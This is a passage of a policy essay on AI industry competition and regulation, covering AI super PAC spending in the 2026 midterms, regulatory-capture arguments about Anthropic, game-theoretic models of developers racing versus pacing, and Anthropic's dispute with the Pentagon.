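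The argument about China is stronger against a pause than against testing. A four-week test delays each American model by at most four weeks, and developers can keep training the next one in the meantime. But that assumes the testing agency has enough staff, which Sacks has reason to doubt. In the same June essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through their regulators, and he asks for reforms to keep AI's medical discoveries from overwhelming the system.

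The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate how models are developed. It also wants Congress, not the states, to set the rules for the national market. The firm has invested in hundreds of start-ups and argues that rules written for large companies would hurt start-ups most. Meta has put its own money into fighting state regulation. In September 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a fund for state elections with tens of millions of dollars. It had already set up a fund for California.

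Nvidia and Anthropic disagree most sharply over selling advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter limits, while Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has called the existing ones a failure. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, because the limits cost Nvidia sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Huang has also said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

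### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the election money passed through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a reported budget of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

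The network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, a figure that included non-profit advocacy groups. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported a lower total of $50.8 million, based on filings.

Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded its non-profit arm, Public First Action. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the terms of both gifts rule out using the money to influence any candidate's election. A gift that pays for public education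 can still free other donors' money for campaigns, which weakens the restriction. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money, which the network's super PAC can spend on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a somewhat lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, while Rogelberg counted $19 million on Bores's side by including other pro-safety groups.

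Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Leading the Future had defeated Bores without getting a more favourable member of Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly aimed at other politicians. The message is that legislators who sponsor AI rules without the industry's agreement can expect an expensive opponent. But other politicians could also see that Bores attracted more money in support than was spent against him.

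Both networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows the Bores primary and some of the races for which Sataua gives figures.

| Race | Candidate | Main AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Alex Bores | Public First, about $15m for; Leading the Future, over $8.1m against | Lost |
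| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future's Republican fund and a pro-data-centre fund, $4.8m for | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 for | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 for | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 for | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 for | Won |

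In Florida, the light-regulation network backed the Democrat and the safety network backed the Republican, so the dispute doesn't follow party lines. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. Together with the cryptocurrency industry's funds, they spent about $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

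The results do not show that voters were voting for safety testing. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Data centres raise worries about local electricity bills and land, which have little to do with whether a model might help someone build a weapon. A survey Rogelberg cites ranked AI only 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

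### The regulatory capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this for some time. The argument is that safety rules impose costs that depend little on a company's size, because a model has to pass the same tests however many customers it has. Suppose that tests, audits and compliance staff cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. The smaller company may sell itself or close, and investors who foresee this may never fund the next one. Anthropic loses $10 million but keeps customers who could otherwise have switched to a competitor. A company can therefore profit from a rule that costs it money, so its request for the rule is weak evidence that the danger is real.

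Regulators also depend on large companies for knowledge. Khan points out that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it measures.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic can afford the staff for a complicated compliance system and a ten-person start-up cannot. But Anthropic's framework would exempt that start-up. It would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Amodei says Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself, and give smaller competitors an advantage.

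That answers the complaint about start-ups, but Anthropic's most serious competitors are companies such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which are well above the thresholds. Anthropic would be among the first companies to face the tests, but probably not the first to fail. In FAR.AI's tests this summer, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and SpaceXAI's did not. A compulsory test at the time might have stopped Google and SpaceXAI and let Anthropic through. This weakens the claim that the rules would mainly burden Anthropic, which proposed them. It is no sign of bad faith, since any good safety test favours the company with the best safeguards.

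Open weights are a harder problem because Anthropic's framework would judge a model as the developer deploys it, including its active safeguards. A company that runs its own model would get credit for its classifiers, but one that publishes the weights would get little, so two equally capable models could get opposite verdicts. That outcome is right if the danger is real, but it is also the one that most helps closed developers such as Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weights models, but no revenue threshold would remove this difference between Anthropic and a large open-weights developer.

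None of this shows that the rules would be bad. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, which large chains probably do find easier to follow. A company's motives, whether self-interested or sincere, don't determine whether the law it proposes is good or would ruin its competitors.

The motive still matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the proposer. A company that wanted protection would ask for low thresholds and oppose sharing the costs of evaluation. Anthropic's thresholds are high, and its framework suggests using government money or a common industry fund to pay evaluators. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a law that requires what it already does, so Anthropic's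 support for the three state laws is weak evidence either way. A better test would be whether it supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, such as a limit on using AI to automate AI research while Anthropic was ahead.

Researchers could also compare what companies say in public with the amendments their lobbyists request in private. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, researchers could look for developers that stop growing just below $500 million in revenue. Companies that oppose rules should get the same scrutiny, because it was also regulatory capture if industry negotiators removed the audit clause from the RAISE Act to save themselves money.

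The charge that Anthropic is trying to shut out start-ups looks weak on present evidence, but critics can fairly say that its rules would favour closed models over open ones, whether or not Anthropic intends that.

### Political opponents as partners

OpenAI's June blueprint named the RAISE Act as one of the laws that Congress should build on. Three weeks later Bores, who co-wrote the act, lost the primary after an $8 million campaign against him by a fund that OpenAI's president had helped to start and finance. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from the fund, but The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, has called OpenAI's account of its role a lie. Even if the fund is separate, as OpenAI says, a potential partner would want to know whether an agreement with the company would also cover its executives' conduct. If it didn't, OpenAI could keep every promise it made while its president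 paid to defeat the legislators who wanted to make those promises binding. Anthropic's corporate gifts exclude election spending but its chief executive's gift does not, so OpenAI can ask a similar question about Anthropic.

This kind of suspicion can change what a developer does even if nobody changes their mind about the dangers of AI. In the assurance game described earlier, holding back is the better choice only if the other developer is more likely than not to do the same. If Anthropic put that chance at 60%, holding back would be worth 2.8 points and racing 2.6. If a hostile campaign lowered its estimate to 45%, holding back would be worth 2.35 and racing 2.45, so Anthropic would race.

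Rivals can learn something from political donations, since giving $25 million costs more than signing an open letter. But a donation shows the donor's view of legislation, and a donor can dislike fifty sets of state rules and still want the leading companies to slow down together. Someone who distrusts regulators may even prefer a private agreement to a law. Anthropic might accept the same agreement as a stopgap until Congress acts. The two could cooperate for a year or two and then disagree over whether to make the agreement law, which is the surest way to bind a company that refuses to join.

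So far the companies have mostly kept their political quarrels separate from their cooperation on safety. OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* five weeks after the Bores primary, and Leading the Future was still active when Altman supported a slowdown and when the White House accord was reached. But these steps required little sacrifice, and a limit on pace would give each company much more to gain by cheating. Members of a coalition could reduce suspicion by disclosing what their executives give to political funds and by promising not to finance campaigns against legislators who propose rules the coalition has adopted.

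## Why competition pushes each developer to go faster

A developer that takes the dangers of AI seriously can still cut its safety work if a rival might otherwise finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model of this problem to show how the danger depends on the number of competitors, how they feel about each other and what they know.

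### Trading safety for speed

In a simple model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4. The winner then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

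Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A developer that expects a rival to misuse AI, or to put it out of business, also has a high *e*, even if it feels no personal dislike.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival winning, so it gains *dse*/μ on average. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *d* of disaster, for an average loss of *d*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety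 if that number is above 1. With five teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and his co-authors derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
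|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make this race more dangerous because each is less likely to win at its current safety level, and so has less to lose by lowering it. Information about capability adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

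Extra teams make the race safer, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a later model, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can either increase or reduce the danger. A developer that discovers a rival close behind may take more risks, but one that discovers it is far behind may give up. If a coalition had inspectors, they would learn how far each member had got, and it may be safer if they didn't tell the other members.

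Competition also makes it harder for developers to share what they know about the danger itself. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two developers that can each detect signs of danger and choose whether to tell the other. The developers wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their position. A developer that receives a warning may also suspect its rival of exaggerating to slow it down. Anthropic's June call for a global pause mechanism met similar suspicion.

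*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a very large disaster may not deter developers from racing, if the disaster would hit all of them and the winner gains a large advantage. Suppose a developer believes that if it waits, its rival will release a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that its own system would carry the same risk. Catastrophe is then equally likely either way, so only the advantage of winning affects the decision, however bad the catastrophe would be. The argument is weaker if a developer can lower the total risk by slowing down on its own.

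### Li Gan's model

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a developer can do that, but it gets only part of the benefit. The model, by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, making its models more capable (capability research), and safety research. At full speed, it devotes 45% to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for capability research only doubles its pace. But better models also speed up the research, and by the end it is ten times as fast for the same compute. At full speed, developers need about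 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and three for the second.

The length of the takeoff, *T* months, depends on the percentage of compute spent on capability research, *x*:

2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1)

If a developer halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the end comes only about four months later, because the developer reaches each later stage with more compute than it would have had at full speed. At *x* = 50, the square root is 1 and *T* is 18 months. At *x* = 25, the square root is 1.414, so *T* = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1.414 × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1)) = 12 × 1.842 = 22.1 months.

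Meanwhile, researchers learn how to make AI safer. At a 5% safety share, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Part of it comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Slowing down gives researchers more time before each dangerous stage, but it also prolongs each stage. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only add risk, and neither competing developers nor a coalition would have a reason to slow down. Gan's model therefore depends, like the dispute about delaying medicine, on how much an extra year of research would improve safety.

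If any developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything. Otherwise, each keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. In the baseline, there are three developers, and the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are tied.

### Why Gan's developers race

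Suppose one developer considers slowing down by a month while the other two carry on. Getting its payoff later lowers the expected value by 0.25%, and the reduced odds of winning the prize lower it by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. Its delay reduces the danger by only a third as much as if all three had slowed down, and its rivals benefit equally without giving anything up. So the developer slows down only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, all three slow down and none loses ground, so a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

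The difference has a large effect on what the developers choose:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lot | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
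| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule that limits research to 0.06% of compute is nearly a pause. No company or government has proposed a slowdown of more than four years in these terms, so the last row is probably a more useful guide to what a coalition could do. A one-year delay still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

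Gan separates the effect of competing for the prize from the effect of each developer counting only part of the danger it adds. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each developer first has to count all of the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the competition afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the competition accounts for 65% of the improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs a safety benefit three times as large to give up any advantage, including its lead in the competition.

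A developer that holds back alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, because each gains slightly less from speed when one competitor is nearly out of the race. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as the one from a common rule. If one developer cuts to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three make the same cut. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of their business, the rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up.

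A simple promise by all three to keep to the common rule would not last either, because each would gain by breaking it, as in the prisoner's dilemma but not the assurance game. But the developers in Gan's model choose one pace and keep it, so they can't respond if a rival speeds up. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model when rivals might sustain a slower pace on their own.

Safety requirements would reduce risk much less without a limit on speed. If every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, competing developers would raise their research share to the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. If a common rule also limited speed, the chance would be 4.1%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

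Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead and each would affect the speed and danger of one shared frontier. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's view that openness reduces the dangers of competition. But Meta's releases of Llama were very different from what Gan describes, because a company that publishes a finished model's weights can keep its next model and most of its methods secret. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, which could use the findings, and considers only the danger of misaligned AI, while critics of open weights worry at least as much about people misusing the models.

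### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the figures as a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for slowing development in the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and describes them as highly uncertain. In the same example, government limits on risk lower the chance of an AI takeover to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would have the same effect, and uses this to estimate how quickly safety research makes AI safer.

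The results are sensitive to that assumption. If safety research were 25% more productive, developers under a common rule would spend 0.22% of their compute on capability research, and the formula gives a takeoff of about 58 months instead of 69. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. Removing the contest would then account for 69% of the improvement if done first and 20% if done second, or 44% on average.

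Competition matters so much in Gan's model partly because of the model's assumptions, too. Gan assumes that competing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest high enough to explain that choice. The model therefore can't show that real developers hurry because of competition, since they might hurry because they think the danger is small.

Gan could not make the model fit for some inputs. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads developers to settle on a 50% research share. This is a serious gap, because published forecasts for this stretch of progress have medians from 9 to 18 months. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its baseline strength, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff spend everything except the safety share on capability research. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at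 full speed is below about 11.8%, because developers would then choose a research share above 50% even without a contest.

Because of that second failure, removing the contest won't persuade an accelerationist developer that puts the danger at 10% to slow down. A common rule would still be in its interest, because the rule makes it count the danger to everyone. In practice, such a developer would probably need to be convinced of the danger or compelled to slow down.

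Gan also gives developers no income from customers during the takeoff, so four of them can devote 95% of their compute to research, 5% to safety and none to serving customers. A real company that did this would lose its revenue at once.

Experts regard competition as a major danger, though their estimates are much lower than 75%. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued, and between 5% and 10% if companies and governments took practical precautions. They could count a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so these figures include events far milder than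 losing control of AI.

### Revenue and share sales

In Gan's model, one developer wins the prize at the end of the takeoff, but real companies compete for customers and investors with every release, and a weak model can hurt them within weeks. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, then stalled at about $50 billion a year. That was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year. People inside the company blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

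OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering its target. It therefore depends on investors' willingness to pay for future growth. If it held back a better model, its sales figures might look much the same as after a bad launch, and investors would have only its word that it had done so on purpose.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. It announced on 18 November that it had priced its shares at $83 and sold about 956 million of them itself, for roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), about 23 times its annual revenue at the August rate, so the new shareholders are counting on a lot of growth. A slowdown could make that growth harder to achieve, and the price of employees' shares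 would fall.

But the share sale gives Anthropic money to operate on if it slows down. As a public benefit corporation, it can also weigh its mission against shareholders' profits more freely than an ordinary company. Whether the listing makes Anthropic more or less cautious probably depends on how it responds the first time a rival overtakes it and its share price drops.

OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026 is weak evidence that it would give up something valuable for safety, although Altman presented it as that kind of sacrifice. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), he said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given what was happening with safety, and that the company felt no pressure to do so. However, The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already inclined to wait until 2027. A main reason then was the stock-market debut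 of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which raised $85 billion but whose shares jumped at first and soon fell sharply. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but OpenAI already had another reason to wait. A private company can also develop AI as fast as a listed one if it can raise the money.

In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested judging success in AI as airlines do, by whether they arrive on time without a crash. Airlines can do this partly because passengers and regulators punish a crash severely. An AI company's investors can see its revenue every quarter, but they have no comparable measure of the catastrophes it avoided.

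### Staff and chips

Developers also compete for a fairly small number of experienced researchers. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI that summer and is now Meta's chief scientist. Many researchers want to work on the best models with plenty of computing power, so a developer that slows down alone risks losing them, including those who would have done its safety work.

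Staff can also push developers to slow down, as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of developing AI irresponsibly. If enough researchers chose employers based on how responsibly they develop AI, slowing down could help a cautious company recruit. Anthropic has relied on this appeal for years, but it has also kept its models at or near the frontier, so nobody knows how many of its staff would stay if it fell behind.

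Commitments to buy computing power create pressure that is harder to escape, because companies order chips and data centres years before they use them. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. A company with commitments this large needs its revenue to keep growing, and it usually achieves that by releasing new models.

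Still, developers that slow down their research can use the freed chips to serve customers. Under Gan's common rule, developers would use about 95% of their compute this way, compared with 45% when they race. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum of about 70%, so that companies can keep earning money while they do less research. A joint slowdown could even increase their income for a time, because they would have more computing time to sell. A company that slows down alone can also sell more, but only until its customers leave for a rival's better model.

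### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic alone held out for limits on how the US Department of Defense could use its AI, and its rivals stepped in. The department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its AI contracts permit any lawful use. He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

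Amodei refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so it threatened far more of Anthropic's business than losing the contract would. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

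Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI said its contract respected them, although the contract relied heavily on existing law to do so. Critics, including some OpenAI staff, doubted that this was enough. Altman then admitted that the company had rushed the deal and that it looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added clearer wording against domestic surveillance. xAI had already accepted the department's terms, and Google reportedly reached a similar agreement in April.

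Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the department could obtain, though it probably helped secure the extra wording in OpenAI's contract. This resembles the rivals' partial response in Gan's model, except that the customer also punished Anthropic. Despite this punishment, Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Some people evidently liked the company better for refusing, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

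The outcome might have been different if the four suppliers had insisted on the same terms. The department would have had to accept the two limits or do without the best American models, unless it found a legal way to compel the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted the same limits. But neither had promised to turn down a contract if the other was excluded for insisting on them, and OpenAI stood to gain the work Anthropic was about to lose.

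## When rivals would hold back without being forced

Unlike the developers in Gan's model, real companies watch each other and can change course within weeks. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other at any moment. In this model, firms that care only about profit sometimes hold back even when no contract or regulator forces them to.

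### Two firms and a safety line

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two years gains two units. The safety line is the level of capability that researchers know how to make safe. It rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the line. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster stays the same or rises as the more capable firm gets further above the line. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because a model above the line stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

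Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Racing raises a firm's profit at rate α, and its rival's racing lowers it at a smaller rate β, so if both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on both firms' positions. If they are level on the safety line, both move at speed *g* and stay on it. If they are level above the line, they pause until it reaches them, unless they are so far above it that waiting would be worse for them than racing on. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, so a firm that breaks away soon has a racing rival behind it. The leader decides when to slow down and let the other firm catch up.

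A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its own, in any situation that might arise. Suppose the hazard is a constant *h* anywhere above the line. Which strategies are equilibria then depends on two cutoffs:

| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

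The cutoffs reflect how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that drops from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α. If its rival slows down too, it gets (1 − *g*)β back, so its net loss is only (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below the lower cutoff, the danger is too small to justify even that loss. Above the upper cutoff, a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing. Between the two, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival responds by slowing down too.

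If the hazard rises with distance from the line, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make joint racing worth the same amount.

### A worked example

Suppose both firms start on the safety line, each earning a profit of 1 a year. They discount future profit at 0.10 a year, and joint racing makes profits grow at 0.05. With *g* at 0.5, pacing halves the growth rate to 0.025. It carries no risk, so it is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 years of current profit. If both race, the hazard acts like extra discounting, and each firm is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*). That is 16.7 at a hazard of 0.01, roughly a 1% chance of disaster a year, and 10 at a hazard of 0.05. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.025.

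This compares only joint payoffs and leaves out the temptation to race while the other firm holds back, which depends on α and β separately. The next table uses α = 0.08 and β = 0.03, which puts the upper cutoff at 0.04. It shows what one firm is worth if both must choose a speed at the start and keep it forever.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Races while rival paces | Paces while rival races |
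|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 7.1 |

At 0.01, each firm prefers to race whatever the other does, and both do better by racing than if both held back. At 0.03 the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and at 0.05 they form an assurance game.

With fixed speeds, two firms facing a hazard of 0.03 would both race. Racing gives a firm 15.4 instead of 13.3 if its rival paces, and 12.5 instead of 8.3 if its rival races. But if each firm can see the other speed up and would immediately start racing for good, a firm that breaks away gets 12.5, less than the 13.3 it gets when both pace. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a racing rival at this hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, such a threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing together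 is worth at least as much as racing together.

Two firms can also be stuck in a race at 0.03, and neither can end it by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, and the leader ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

Even at 0.05, a firm tied with a racing rival loses by pacing alone, because the rival keeps going above the line and the danger stays just as great. A firm in the lead can lower the danger by pacing, because its own model is the one furthest above the line. Racing in every situation therefore stops being an equilibrium above the upper cutoff.

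The example starts with both firms on the safety line, but many cautious people think AI is already well above it. At a hazard of 0.05, two equally advanced firms would pause for up to 4.6 years to let safety research catch up, but at 0.03 they would wait only 1.2 years. If catching up would take longer than that, they race, because by pausing they would lose years of growth while the danger continued. Firms are therefore least likely to pause out of self-interest when safety research is furthest behind, which is a good reason to agree on a slowdown early.

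### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay on the line can move faster and give up less growth. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.025 to 0.01 and from 0.04 to 0.016. But faster safety research may not end a race already under way. If the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the line, racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is low enough, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

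A higher hazard also favours pacing, since racing exposes firms to it and pacing does not. Patience favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race come late and patient firms give later dangers more weight. If the hazard is constant, as in the example, patience does not affect the cutoffs. A company that must show investors growth every quarter probably behaves like an impatient firm.

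### Progress that rivals cannot see

The model so far assumes that each firm always knows its rival's capability. In practice, AI companies often have internal systems that outsiders know little about. Another version of the model adds a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. If both race from then on, the rival cannot catch up.

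If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay. If the hazard is always above the upper cutoff, pacing works at any delay. In between, pacing works only up to a maximum delay. Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that maximum at 5.2 years for the example with a hazard of 0.03, but the result depends heavily on how hard the firms compete. If α is 0.50 and β is 0.45, joint racing still makes profits grow at 0.05, but the maximum delay drops to three and a half months. Those values are probably closer to the AI market, where OpenAI's revenue grew by half in a single quarter.

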